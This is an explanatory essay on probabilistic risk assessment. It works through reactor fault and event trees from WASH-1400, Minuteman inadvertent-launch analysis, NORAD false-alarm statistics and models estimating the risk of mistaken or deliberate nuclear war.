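# Probabilistic risk assessment from nuclear reactors to deterrence and AI

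## How a reactor safety study turns component failures into a probability

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating the likelihood and consequences of accidents that are rare or have never happened. An analyst breaks the accident into smaller events, such as a pipe bursting or a pump failing to start, assigns each one a probability, and combines these into a probability for the whole accident. The techniques developed in American missile and space programmes in the 1960s and matured in the nuclear power industry during the 1970s. They now play a large part in how the United States regulates its reactors, as Bartel describes in the official history *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016).

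Analysts have since applied the same reasoning to the mistaken launch of nuclear missiles, the breakdown of deterrence between nuclear powers, terrorist attacks and, most recently, harm from artificial intelligence. Reactor failures mostly involve pumps, valves and the people who look after them, whereas these other dangers depend heavily on people, and perhaps AI systems, that choose when to act, learn from experience and may change their plans once they find out what the analyst concluded. Critics argue that a probability calculated by the reactor method can be badly misleading in such cases. Reactors are still the place to start, because the method fits them best and later versions borrow parts of it.

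### An accident nobody could count

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers usually call WASH-1400 after its document number, was the model for much of the risk assessment that followed. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began the study in the summer of 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sixty people, plus consultants, spent three years and about four million dollars on it. The AEC wanted a realistic estimate of the risk that accidents at commercial reactors posed to the public, in a form that people could compare with the risks of air crashes, dam failures and hurricanes.

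The risk of an ordinary hazard can be estimated by counting past accidents. Americans had about 15 million car accidents in 1971, and roughly one in 300 killed somebody, which makes 50,000 deaths a year. An insurer could expect a similar number the next year. Reactors had too little operating history for this method. About 50 commercial plants were running, and no core had melted in some 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). Military reactors brought the total to almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inferred that accidents should be rarer than one in 1,000 per reactor-year, but the record was too short to distinguish one in 2,000 from one in two million. For the hundred plants the industry expected by about 1980, the first rate means a meltdown every 20 years and the second means one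 every 20,000.

Regulators had previously worked without probabilities. Under what they called deterministic design, a plant's designer worked through a list of credible mishaps, such as the loss of outside electricity, and provided safety features for each. Bartel explains that which mishaps counted as credible was a matter of engineering judgement.

When the AEC did ask for numbers, the estimates varied enormously. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a 1957 study that projected 3,400 deaths from a worst-case accident but could only poll experts on its likelihood. They favoured a figure near one in a million per reactor-year. In the 1960s, one contractor's figures allowed for a major accident every 500 years of operation, while a second estimate ranged from 10⁻⁸ down to 10⁻¹⁶. General Electric, which built reactors, put the chance of a reactor failing to shut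 down after a routine disturbance below one in 400 trillion. The AEC's staff estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in a thousand demands. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who met Rasmussen to plan the new project, called the company's figure nonsense. He also had doubts about the project, asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

### What counts as the risk

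Six years after the study came out, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the subject the definition that reactor regulators still use. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each possible accident is then one line of a table, with a scenario s, a likelihood p and a consequence x, and the risk is the entire table:

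R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common shorthand of risk as probability times consequence. An accident that kills one person every year and an accident that kills 10,000 people once in 10,000 years both average one death a year, but hardly anybody regards them as equally bad. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep the accident scenarios separate, sort them by severity, and add up their probabilities, starting with the worst. The resulting risk curve gives the chance of at least a given level of damage.

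The same paper distinguishes frequency from probability, which people tend to confuse. A frequency is the outcome of repeated trials, real or imaginary, such as the number of failures per thousand starts of a pump. A probability, as Kaplan and Garrick use the word, measures how confident somebody is, given what they know. An engineer can therefore hold a probability about a frequency, and be 90 per cent sure, say, that cores melt less often than once in 3,000 reactor-years. For that reason, Kaplan and Garrick were not satisfied with a single curve either, and wanted a family of curves to show how unsure the analyst was about the frequencies.

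### From a broken pipe to a melted core

Almost all the radioactivity in a reactor core stays in the fuel unless the fuel melts. Fuel melts only if it produces heat faster than the coolant carries it away. This can happen even after the reactor shuts down, because radioactive decay at first continues to produce about 7 per cent of the previous power. Two kinds of event can make the fuel overheat. In a loss-of-coolant accident, a pipe or vessel breaks and the water escapes. In a transient, a disturbance such as a power cut calls for a shutdown, and then either the shutdown fails or the systems for removing decay heat fail.

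The first step is to list these initiating events, the disturbances that start an accident sequence, and estimate how often each occurs per year. Rasmussen's team estimated that a small break in the cooling system, half an inch to two inches across, would occur about once in 1,000 reactor-years, and a break of more than six inches a tenth as often. Loss of outside electricity was far more common, at about once every five years.

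Next comes the event tree, a diagram that works forward from the starting event through branches to the possible outcomes. After a large pipe break, four things matter: electric power, the emergency cooling system, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the plant, and the containment building. The analyst writes them across the top of the page in the order in which they act and splits the path at each, with success above and failure below. Four systems make 2⁴, or 16, paths. Many of these make no sense, because without electricity the other systems cannot work whatever condition they are in, and striking them out removes about half. The frequency of a path that remains is

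f(sequence) = f(initiating event) × P(system A fails) × P(system B fails, given that A has failed) × …

The team left success branches out of the product because their probabilities are close to 1. A system that fails one time in a hundred, for example, works with probability 0.99. The team also simplified by treating a system in doubtful, half-working condition as failed and by having no category for a partly melted core.

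Every failure branch now needs a probability. Entire safety systems fail too seldom to yield statistics, so the analyst builds a fault tree for each, using a technique that Bell Labs devised in 1962 for the US ballistic missile programme, according to Wellock. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, the top event, and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The combinations meet at gates. At an OR gate any one of the inputs is enough, and at an AND gate all of them must occur together. For two inputs:

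- OR: P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B), which is very nearly P(A) + P(B) when both are small
- AND: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B), provided that A and B are independent

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission illustrated the gates with a plant's electricity supply. Safety equipment runs on alternating current, but direct current operates the controls that switch the alternating current on, so losing either one disables the equipment. If each fails with probability 0.001, the OR gate gives 0.002. Alternating current can come from the grid or from diesel generators on the site, and only the loss of both cuts it off, which calls for an AND gate one level down. The analyst continues down the levels until reaching failures for which records exist, such as a valve sticking, a relay not closing, or a technician leaving a switch in the wrong position.

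A large tree is hard to take in by eye. Boolean algebra, the arithmetic of true and false, reduces it to a list of cut sets. A cut set is a set of basic failures that together are enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if the system would survive without any one of them. The electricity example has two minimal cut sets: the loss of direct current on its own, and the loss of the grid together with the diesels. When failures are independent and rare,

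P(top event) ≈ the sum, over all minimal cut sets, of the product of the probabilities in each

The list of cut sets is useful even before anyone adds numbers to it, because a cut set with only one member shows where a single fault would disable the whole system, however much backup equipment there is.

The team then needed failure data. A few hundred reactor-years of operation had produced too few pump and valve failures, so the team drew on data from chemical plants and fossil-fuelled power stations, where similar parts work in similar conditions. Specialists raised the rates for parts that would have to run in hot steam and radiation. Records of human error were sparse, so the team relied partly on judgement for those rates. Most of the failure rates had ranges that spanned a factor of 10 or 100, and a few spanned a factor of 1,000. The team treated each rate as a spread of possible values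 and sampled repeatedly at random from these spreads (the Monte Carlo technique) to get a middle value and a range for each system. Most safety systems had estimated failure probabilities between one in 10,000 and one in 100. Human mistakes and time out of service for testing or repair were important contributors in roughly half of them.

The analyst then multiplies those numbers along each path of the event tree and adds up the frequencies of all the paths that end in a melted core.

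### Two pumps and one power supply

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a plant has a disturbance 0.01 times a year, or once a century on average, and that either of two pumps can then keep the core cool. Each pump fails with probability 0.01. Both use the same electricity supply, which fails with probability 0.0001.

The event tree has a single branch point, where cooling either works or fails. The fault tree for the failure branch has "no cooling" at the top and an OR gate below it. One input to the OR gate is the loss of the shared supply. The other is an AND gate that joins the failures of the two pumps.

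| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pump 1 and pump 2 | 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Shared power supply | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Cooling system as a whole | 0.0001 + 0.0001 | about 0.0002 |

The frequency of the sequence is then 0.01 × 0.0002 = 0.000002, or about two in a million per year. The result is a rate because it is the product of a rate and a probability.

An engineer can now use the calculation to compare design changes. A third pump on the same power supply would reduce the probability of the pump cut set from one in 10,000 to one in a million, but cooling would still fail with a probability of about one in 10,000, because the power supply would be as likely to fail as before. The third pump would halve the frequency, and a fourth would barely reduce it further. Money for a fourth pump would be better spent on improving the power supply.

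Real sequences are calculated the same way, but with more terms. One important sequence in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission study begins when a plant loses outside electricity, which happens about 0.2 times a year. The back-up pumps that feed water to the steam generators then fail with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. If they do, the core melts unless outside power returns within about an hour, and the probability that it doesn't is 0.2. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.2 × 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.2 = 6 × 10⁻⁶, or six core melts in a million years of operation.

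The formula for a sequence includes "given that" because a system's probability of failure can depend on what has already failed. The middle number is the back-up system's probability of failure during a power cut. With outside electricity available, that probability is only 4 × 10⁻⁵. The system is more likely to fail in a power cut because some of its pumps then depend on diesel generators, and at this site two reactors shared one of the generators. Using the lower figure would have given 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ for the sequence, nearly three quarters too low.

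### One in 20,000

Rasmussen's team applied this method to two plants that were about to start operating, one for each of the two main American designs. The sequences for Surry, a pressurized water reactor in Virginia, added up to a core-melt frequency of about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Those for Peach Bottom, a boiling water reactor in Pennsylvania, added up to about 3 × 10⁻⁵. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's headline result was the rounded average, 5 × 10⁻⁵, or about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴, or about one in 3,300. With 100 reactors in operation, the central figure implies one chance in 200 of a core melt somewhere in the country each year.

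That was about 50 times higher than the one in a million that people in the industry often quoted, and the breakdown shows why. A severed large pipe contributed only about 3 × 10⁻⁶ at Surry. The smallest breaks contributed about 2 × 10⁻⁵, because they are ten times as likely and the cooling systems for them are not much more reliable. At Peach Bottom, a large share came from routine shutdowns. These happen about ten times a year, so even if the heat-removal system fails in only 1.6 of every million shutdowns, the rate of core melts is nearly 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

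A melted core is not yet a death toll. The team sorted around 1,000 core-melt sequences into a few categories by how much radioactivity would escape and when, and combined those with weather records and with census counts for the land around reactor sites. It calculated 140,000 combinations by computer, each with the probability

P(release) × P(weather) × P(population exposed)

The multiplication is sound only if the three have no bearing on one another. A violent storm might conceivably cause an accident, the team conceded, but it would also scatter the radioactivity so fast that the harm would shrink. The outcome is a risk curve of the kind that Kaplan and Garrick later described:

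| Deaths within about a year of the accident | Chance per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300 (the largest toll calculated) | about 1 in a billion |

In these calculations, the most likely core melt killed nobody. At a plant like Surry, the molten fuel would probably sink through the floor into the ground, which would trap most of the radioactivity. Thousands of deaths would require a large release, bad weather and a dense population downwind, all at once. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission put the chance of an accident with 1,000 or more deaths at one in a million per year for 100 reactors, the same as for a meteor striking an American city. Such comparisons were heavily criticized, and the Commission partly rejected the study in 1979, as Wellock recounts. The figures are best taken as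 an example of what the method produces.

### What the method needs from its inputs

Some weaknesses in the inputs do little harm. A designer choosing between two pumps may need failure rates that are right to within a factor of three, but Rasmussen's team argued that an estimate of catastrophe can tolerate errors of a factor of ten or more, because one in 20,000 and one in 2,000 are both informative to somebody who had no idea whether to expect one in a hundred or one in a billion. Stability matters more than precision, since a rate from last year's records helps predict next year's failures only if their causes stay the same. For this reason the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned readers not to multiply its result by the 1,000 reactors then expected by 2000, because the later plants would differ from the earlier ones, much as air travel had become safer with experience.

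The method also needs parts and states that an analyst can define. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a training manual for the Commission's staff and contractors, describes a system as a "deterministic entity" with discrete elements that interact. "Deterministic" here means that one can say what the system is and where it ends. The handbook contrasts the plumbing of a house, which can be analysed this way, with Dante's Inferno, which cannot, even though Dante divided it into levels. A pump either delivers enough water or does not, and once someone has decided how much is enough, two engineers looking at the same pump will agree on which state it is in.

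The list of scenarios can never be proved complete. Critics of WASH-1400 worried about accidents nobody had thought of, and Kaplan and Garrick granted the point. They proposed adding a category for "everything else" to the table and estimating its probability from the fact that no such accident had happened yet. Reactor analysts have a better guide in physics. A large release requires molten fuel, and fuel melts only when it receives more heat than the coolant can remove, so engineers can focus on what could cause that imbalance. Even so, the WASH-1400 team had dismissed fires as unimportant on general grounds before cables burned at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. After analyzing that fire, the team estimated that such events might add about a fifth to the core-melt frequency.

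The calculation is harder when failures depend on each other. Suppose the two pumps in the invented example came from the same faulty batch, so that when the first fails, the second fails one time in ten instead of one time in a hundred. The probability of the pump cut set rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, and cooling fails more than five times as often. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts fail together for one shared reason. The product rule gives the wrong answer when the analyst does not know about such a link.

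A reactor automatically meets the remaining condition because its parts do not respond to the analysis. At Surry, two valves in series kept high-pressure water out of pipes too weak to hold it. The plant's routine would not reveal whether one valve had stuck open, so the reactor could keep running with only the other in place. The team estimated the frequency of the resulting accident at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per year, which made it the leading source of large releases at the plant, and calculated that testing each valve monthly would cut that frequency about twentyfold. Publishing these figures did not change how likely the valves were to stick. Owners and regulators do react to such a finding, but they want the frequency to fall, and the analyst can redraw the tree for the altered plant.

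The model assigns operators a failure rate, as it does valves. They sometimes misread a gauge or forget a switch, and training may lower the rate, but the calculation assumes that none of them is searching for the combination of failures that would melt the core. A saboteur could use the list of minimal cut sets to choose targets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission left sabotage out of its totals because Rasmussen's team found no convincing way to estimate the probability that anyone would attempt it.

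## Fault trees for accidental launch and false alarms

Bell Labs devised the first fault trees to work out whether faulty equipment could launch a Minuteman, a nuclear missile that the US Air Force kept ready to fire in underground silos. Boeing adopted the method for a later version of the missile. In the 1980s, analysts began applying similar reasoning to another kind of accident, in which warning equipment falsely indicates an attack and a leader orders a launch in response.

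A stuck relay might launch a missile on its own, but a false alarm starts a war only if someone believes it and orders a launch. An estimate of the risk from false alarms therefore needs a probability for the order as well as for the alarm. The two cases are easy to confuse because both are called "inadvertent". Weapons engineers use "inadvertent launch" for a launch that nobody ordered, while writers on strategy use "inadvertent nuclear war" for a war that a leader orders by mistake.

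### Launches that nobody ordered

Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from about 1963, reprints parts of the Bell Labs study and defines two top events. An inadvertent launch was an unwanted ignition of a missile's first stage, caused by one or more faults, while the silo cover was open. It counted as a launch wherever the missile then went. A faulty launch was an authorized launch that malfunctioned and brought an armed warhead down outside the permitted area.

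Boeing divided its sample tree for inadvertent launch into three branches. In the first, a fault starts the final launch sequence, which then runs to the end. In the second, no command arrives, but random failures produce the same events that a command would. In the third, failures have already completed some of the steps, and the sequence starts partway through. The trees extended down to individual relays and switches. One of the Bell Labs trees covered the chance that stray signals in the cables would form the 18-bit firing code.

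Bell Labs explained fault-tree logic with a domestic hot-water tank. The tank bursts if its relief valve sticks and any one of three other parts fails to turn off the gas. The order of the failures matters. If the gas stays on while the valve still works, water floods the basement and somebody fixes the heater. If the valve stuck months earlier, no flood warns anyone before the tank bursts.

Boeing therefore gave each fault a duration τ as well as a failure rate λ. A fault that normal maintenance would find and repair counted as lasting 48 hours. One that only a periodic test could reveal lasted for the whole interval between tests, plus the time until repair or shutdown. Two independent faults then coincide at a rate of about

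λ₁ × λ₂ × (τ₁ + τ₂)

Suppose two faults each occur once in 10,000 hours and last 48 hours. They will coincide about once in 120 years, or about once in 15 years if one of them goes unnoticed for a month. Boeing multiplied the rate for one missile by 50 because a squadron had 50 missiles.

Failure rates came from a Boeing compilation for Minuteman's electronic parts or from equivalent compilations by other suppliers. Boeing called the final result the safety constant. For inadvertent launch, this was the probability of such a launch from a squadron over the life of the system. The plan describes a method but does not estimate the danger. It writes the target only as 10⁻ˣ, with the exponent unspecified, because Boeing meant to give the targets in later volumes.

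Boeing, describing its own product, wrote in *Fault Tree for Safety*, a later guide for aircraft engineers, that the Minuteman trees had revealed many hazards in time for designers to remove or control them, and that the Air Force rated Minuteman its safest intercontinental missile. Bell Labs gave a more specific example, a launch enable system that the Air Force had added to protect against accidents. The system's fault tree consisted mostly of OR gates, so many single faults could arm a missile's safety switch. The designers had deliberately made the system fail in the armed position so that it would not make the squadron more vulnerable to enemy action.

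People hardly appear in the Minuteman fault trees. Boeing's definition of a fault excluded human intervention, and the analysis started from a system that was "properly connected and properly operated". The trees have no box for the decision to launch, because an inadvertent launch happens without that decision and a faulty launch happens after it. When Boeing later tried to include pilots in its aircraft fault trees, it found that putting numbers on human capability was "a slow and sometimes painful process".

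The Pentagon continued to use these methods. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996), each weapon system normally receives an inadvertent launch analysis, which is usually based on a fault tree or PRA and covers human actions as well as component failures. A separate unauthorized launch analysis covers deliberate launches without orders. Either analysis may be qualitative.

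Warhead designers had to ensure that if the high explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT is no more than one in a million. Engineers used methods based on PRA to assess warhead safety features, but few studies explored how an accident during a crisis might lead to war, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023).

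### Seven years of false alarms

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) watches for missiles with satellites that detect the heat of rocket exhaust and with radars that track objects in flight. Its officers respond to a possible attack in stages. After a report from one kind of sensor, they hold a missile display conference to check the information. If a second kind of sensor confirms the report, they hold a threat assessment conference. If they then have high confidence that the attack is real, they call a missile attack conference, which brings in the president.

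Almost all the public data on how often false alarms occur cover 1977 to 1983. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives the yearly numbers of missile display conferences, which from lowest to highest were 43, 70, 78, 149, 186, 218 and 255. There were two threat assessment conferences in each of three years and none in the other four. No missile attack conference is known to have taken place in the United States. NORAD stopped releasing its false-alarm rates in the mid-1980s. The US military still has written procedures for avoiding and managing warning errors (summarized in Hayes, 2026), but error rates cannot be inferred from them.

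Causes of false alarms have included weather, wild animals, a faulty computer chip and a training tape loaded at the wrong time. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes one case in which the control centre at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado reported an attack, and American leaders discovered the mistake only when they looked at the raw satellite data, which showed no launches. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* covers four serious incidents. Three were resolved when satellite data showed no sign of a massive attack. The fourth began when a satellite system registered reflected sunlight as the flames of a handful of missiles.

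### Launching too easily or too late

A country can reduce the risk of reacting to a false alarm by waiting for better evidence, but if it waits too long it may lose the ability to respond to a real attack. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, modelled both risks together. The model covered the sensors, communication links and computers that produce a warning, the steps for authorizing a launch, and, roughly, which American forces would survive a first strike. They proposed a way to calculate the probabilities of an accidental strike and of being unable to respond under a given policy. The country might be unable to respond because the command system malfunctioned or because the attack had destroyed part of its forces.

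Barrett and colleagues compared four policies: launch on impact, launch on attack assessment, launch under attack and launch on warning. The difference between the last two matters most for false alarms. As they define it, launch on warning lets leaders consider firing when either satellites or radar report an attack, while launch under attack requires reports from both.

Boeing's rule for coinciding faults shows how much the second sensor could help. If satellites and radar each produce one serious ten-minute false alarm a year, a country that acts on either sensor will face two false alarms a year. Waiting for both would reduce that to about one in 26,000 years. This estimate assumes that the alarms are independent, so it would not hold if there were a common-cause failure, such as a shared computer sending false data to both displays. Waiting for a second sensor also takes minutes that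 a country under attack from a nearby submarine may not have.

Paté-Cornell and Neu used the model to examine how the two error probabilities change as a country moves away from launch on impact. They called their treatment of surviving forces "very crude" but recommended the method as a way to understand the trade-offs. The model uses equipment data up to the point where the warning reaches whoever must act on it, and then applies a launch policy chosen by the analyst. A warning that meets the policy's standard counts as grounds for a launch, so the model does not need a separate estimate of whether a frightened or sceptical president would follow the policy.

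### An even chance in a long crisis

*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) applied the NORAD data to a superpower crisis. It assumed a policy of launch on warning and looked for false alarms that officers could not explain before leaders had to decide. In the model, alarms arrive at random, each takes a variable time to resolve, and the flight time of the apparent missile sets the deadline. The paper concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger a nuclear attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises.

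Wallace and colleagues were uncertain about the deadline, so they gave it optimistic, best-guess and pessimistic values. For an alarm that looked like a missile from a submarine near the Soviet coast, their best guess was that Soviet leaders would have no time to decide. They therefore urged the superpowers to dismantle weapons with short flight times and to improve communication in a crisis.

One half is the probability that, during a crisis, a leader faces an unresolved alarm and great pressure to fire. It is not the probability of war, because Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how likely the leader would then be to attack. Anyone who reads "severe enough to trigger an attack" as "will trigger an attack" assumes that this probability is 1. Wallace and colleagues also did not estimate how often crises happen, so their figure does not translate into a risk per year.

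### From a false alarm to a launch order

Barrett and colleagues supplied both missing numbers. Their fault tree's top event is an American or Russian launch in response to a mistaken sign of attack, and its two main branches cover calm periods and crises. They assumed that Russian warning procedures were equivalent to American ones and that false alarms had continued at the rates of 1977 to 1983.

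In a calm period, they assumed, leaders would consider firing only if two kinds of sensor agreed. The chain therefore starts with threat assessment conferences:

launches per year = alarms per year × P(alarm reaches leaders) × P(leaders launch)

For the two probabilities they needed a way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If an event has failed to occur in n opportunities, and every probability between 0 and 1 seemed equally plausible beforehand, then the remaining uncertainty about its probability p follows the curve

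f(p) = (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ

The average of this curve is 1/(n + 2). With two alarms a year over the 37 years considered, n is 74, and the average chance that an alarm reaches the leaders is 1/76.

The chance of a launch rests on a single case. In 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible missile from an American submarine, and Russia's leaders considered the alarm and decided not to fire. One case without a launch makes n equal to 1, for which the paper's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives the curve 2(1 − p). Its average is 1/3. Putting the averages together gives

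2 × 1/76 × 1/3 ≈ 0.009 launches per year

or about one in 114 years. Barrett and colleagues sampled from the whole range of each input, so this is only an illustration, but it reveals something odd about the method. With four alarms a year, n becomes 148 and the answer is 4 × 1/150 × 1/3, which is again about 0.009. Twice as many alarms make each one look half as likely to reach a leader, because twice as many have passed harmlessly. Barrett and colleagues noticed that this effect partly cancels the benefit of having fewer alarms. The calm-period estimate comes mostly from the number of years without a disaster, and the NORAD counts contribute little to it.

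Crises work differently. Barrett and colleagues cite Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for high confidence. High tension already counts as a warning from intelligence, so one false alarm from one sensor could complete the pair. An ordinary missile display conference, of which there may be more than a hundred a year, then becomes dangerous if officers cannot explain the signal in time. The chance of that is

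P(not resolved in time) = e^(−w/y)

where w is the number of minutes available for a decision and y is the average number of minutes needed to resolve an alarm. The most likely value of y was 3.5 minutes, in a range from 1 to 6. The table applies the most likely values of w to a three-week crisis. At 149 alarms a year, the middle value in the NORAD data, a country would have 8.6 alarms in that time. Each row supposes that all of them look like the same kind of attack.

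| Country warned and apparent attack | Minutes to decide | Chance that an alarm is not resolved | Unresolved alarms in three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, land-based missile | 20.25 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Russia, land-based missile | 16 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| United States, submarine missile | 3.25 | 0.40 | 3.4 |
| Russia, submarine missile | about 0 | about 1 | 8.6 |

To turn the last column into an annual risk, the analyst multiplies by the frequency of crises and by the chance of a launch. Barrett and colleagues took 0.02 crises a year as most likely, from the engineer Martin Hellman's estimate of one in 50 years, and allowed anything from 0 to 0.06. The probability of a launch averaged one half. For Russian alarms that look like land-based missiles, this gives

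0.02 × 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.0009 launches per year

The model also allows for officers not passing the alarm on to their leaders, which lowers the risk. For alarms that look like submarine missiles, however, at least one is almost certain to go unresolved in any three-week crisis. Further alarms therefore add little to the risk, which depends on how often crises happen and what people do when the alarm arrives.

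### One in 14 or one in 5,000

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times with different inputs and obtained an average probability of mistaken launch of 0.02 per year and a median of 0.009. Their 90 per cent range ran from 0.0002 to 0.07. When they assumed that leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the average fell to 0.01 and the median to 0.003, with a range from 0.00001 to 0.05, a factor of 5,000.

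These figures cover only one route to nuclear war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, later described 14 scenarios, which differ in whether a state intends to strike first, whether a crisis or conventional war comes beforehand, and whether there is a false alarm.

The comparisons between policies are more useful than the totals, because an error in the launch probability changes the risk before and after a policy change by a similar factor. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each could convince the other that it was doing so, leaders would have more time to decide. The median risk would fall from 0.009 to 0.003 a year, or to 0.005 if only one country did it. Taking both countries' forces off alert half the time, in a way that the other side could not detect, would roughly halve the risk. The errors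 affect both estimates similarly only if the policy does not alter how leaders behave. Barrett and colleagues warned that a country might exploit the expectation that its submarines would stay away to make a surprise attack.

The model also includes a terrorist nuclear explosion that leaders mistake for the start of a war. This contributes little, with a median of 0.0006 alarms a year reaching leaders, compared with 0.01 from ordinary false alarms. But this result assumes that terrorists strike at a random moment. Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that terrorists might wait for a crisis or imitate a missile attack, which could make the true risk higher.

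The equipment data only cover events up to the point where an unresolved alarm reaches a president. For the probability that a leader would then launch during a crisis, Barrett and colleagues used a uniform distribution from 0 to 1, which treats a leader who would never fire and one who would always fire as equally plausible. They chose it because they knew of no mistaken alarm that had reached a leader during a crisis. The average of one half comes from that distribution and would be the same for any president of either country. The study left out most of the research on how leaders make nuclear decisions, and it treated the chance of a crisis as independent of whether the two governments escalate or back down. The launch probability was one of the inputs that most affected the spread of the results, along with the time available to decide, the number of threat assessment conferences and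 the chance that an alarm looks like a land-based missile. NORAD could narrow some of these ranges by publishing its records of false alarms since 1983, but the range for the launch probability in a crisis would still run from 0 to 1.

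## Event chains from crisis to nuclear war

A nuclear war could also begin without a false alarm. In a confrontation where neither government backs down, one may use a nuclear weapon even though it knows that the other has not. That would be a failure of deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. Martin Hellman, the Stanford engineer whose figure for crises Barrett and colleagues used, found no published estimate of how often to expect deterrence to fail, so he offered a preliminary one in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (Hellman, 2008). Baum and colleagues later found only a handful of older models of how nuclear war might start, although the subject was seven decades old.

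Hellman borrowed the idea of an accident chain, a single path through an event tree. He was working alone, so he followed only one path, a crisis over Cuba.

### Three provocations and one crisis

The chain has four steps, which Hellman's course handout *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2012) sets out for students. Something happens that could start a major crisis, the crisis follows, somebody uses a nuclear weapon, and the fighting grows into a full-scale war. As for a reactor sequence, Hellman multiplies the yearly rate of initiating events (λ) by the probability of each later step:

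λ(war) = λ(initiating events) × P₁ × P₂ × P₃

| Step | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | 0.06 per year | Three in 50 years |
| P₁: the event becomes a major crisis | 1/3 | One of the three did |
| P₂: the crisis leads to nuclear use | 0.1 to 0.5 | Participants' estimates from 1962, adjusted |
| P₃: nuclear use leads to full-scale war | 0.1 to 0.5 | Judgement |

The lowest values multiply to 0.0002 and the highest to 0.005, so Hellman put the risk at 0.02 to 0.5 per cent per year, or between one war in 5,000 years and one in 200. He called this a lower bound because it left out every other way a war could start, but the estimate is a lower bound only if the four inputs are not too high. He noted that a modern reactor should fail catastrophically less than once in a million years, so the risk from deterrence was like the risk of living among 200 to 5,000 reactors.

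The first initiating event was the American deployment of missiles in Turkey from 1961, which helped lead the Soviet Union to put missiles in Cuba. The second was Ronald Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, although lifting the blockade had been one of the concessions that ended the 1962 crisis. The third was the American plan for a missile defence system in eastern Europe. In July 2008, a few months after Hellman's paper came out, people in the Russian military responded to that plan by threatening to base nuclear-capable bombers in Cuba.

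Hellman used one third because only the first event led to a full crisis. He considered lowering the estimate on the grounds that governments had learned from 1962, but two further provocations suggested that they had not learned enough. He treated the two arguments as offsetting and kept the estimate at one third.

Baum and colleagues objected that he should have used ranges for these inputs as well, because with slightly different luck there could have been no initiating events, or five or six. But the number of initiating events makes no difference to the result, provided that one of them became a crisis. The product of the two historical inputs depends only on the number of crises, and there was one, the Cuban missile crisis. Three events in 50 years, one third of which became crises, gives 3/50 × 1/3, or one crisis in 50 years. Six events would give 6/50 × 1/6, which is the same.

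A single event is weak evidence about a rate. If such crises occurred at random once in 20 years on average, 50 years would still contain at most one about 29 per cent of the time. If they occurred once in 200 years on average, 50 years would contain at least one about 22 per cent of the time.

### What Kennedy's advisers thought

No crisis had ever reached the third step, so Hellman relied on the judgments of people who had managed the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. John F. Kennedy, according to his speechwriter, put the odds of war "somewhere between one out of three and even". Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, feared he would not live out the week. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, estimated the odds at one in 100, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, recalled that he and his colleagues had seen no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

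Taken at face value, these opinions support a probability anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent. Hellman raised the lower end to 10 per cent because Bundy and Dillon had been unaware of two dangers. Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against the invasion that several of Kennedy's advisers favoured. McNamara later said that the troops would almost surely have used these weapons against an invasion force.

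With Bundy's 1 per cent, the low end of the final range would have been one war in 50,000 years instead of one in 5,000. Hellman later remembered his 2008 range as 0.01 to 0.5, but the published total follows only from a lower bound of 0.1. Kennedy, like Bundy, did not know about the torpedoes and had paid little attention to the possibility of battlefield weapons. The later discoveries are a reason to raise everyone's estimate, but they do not show that Kennedy judged the odds better than Bundy on what both men knew.

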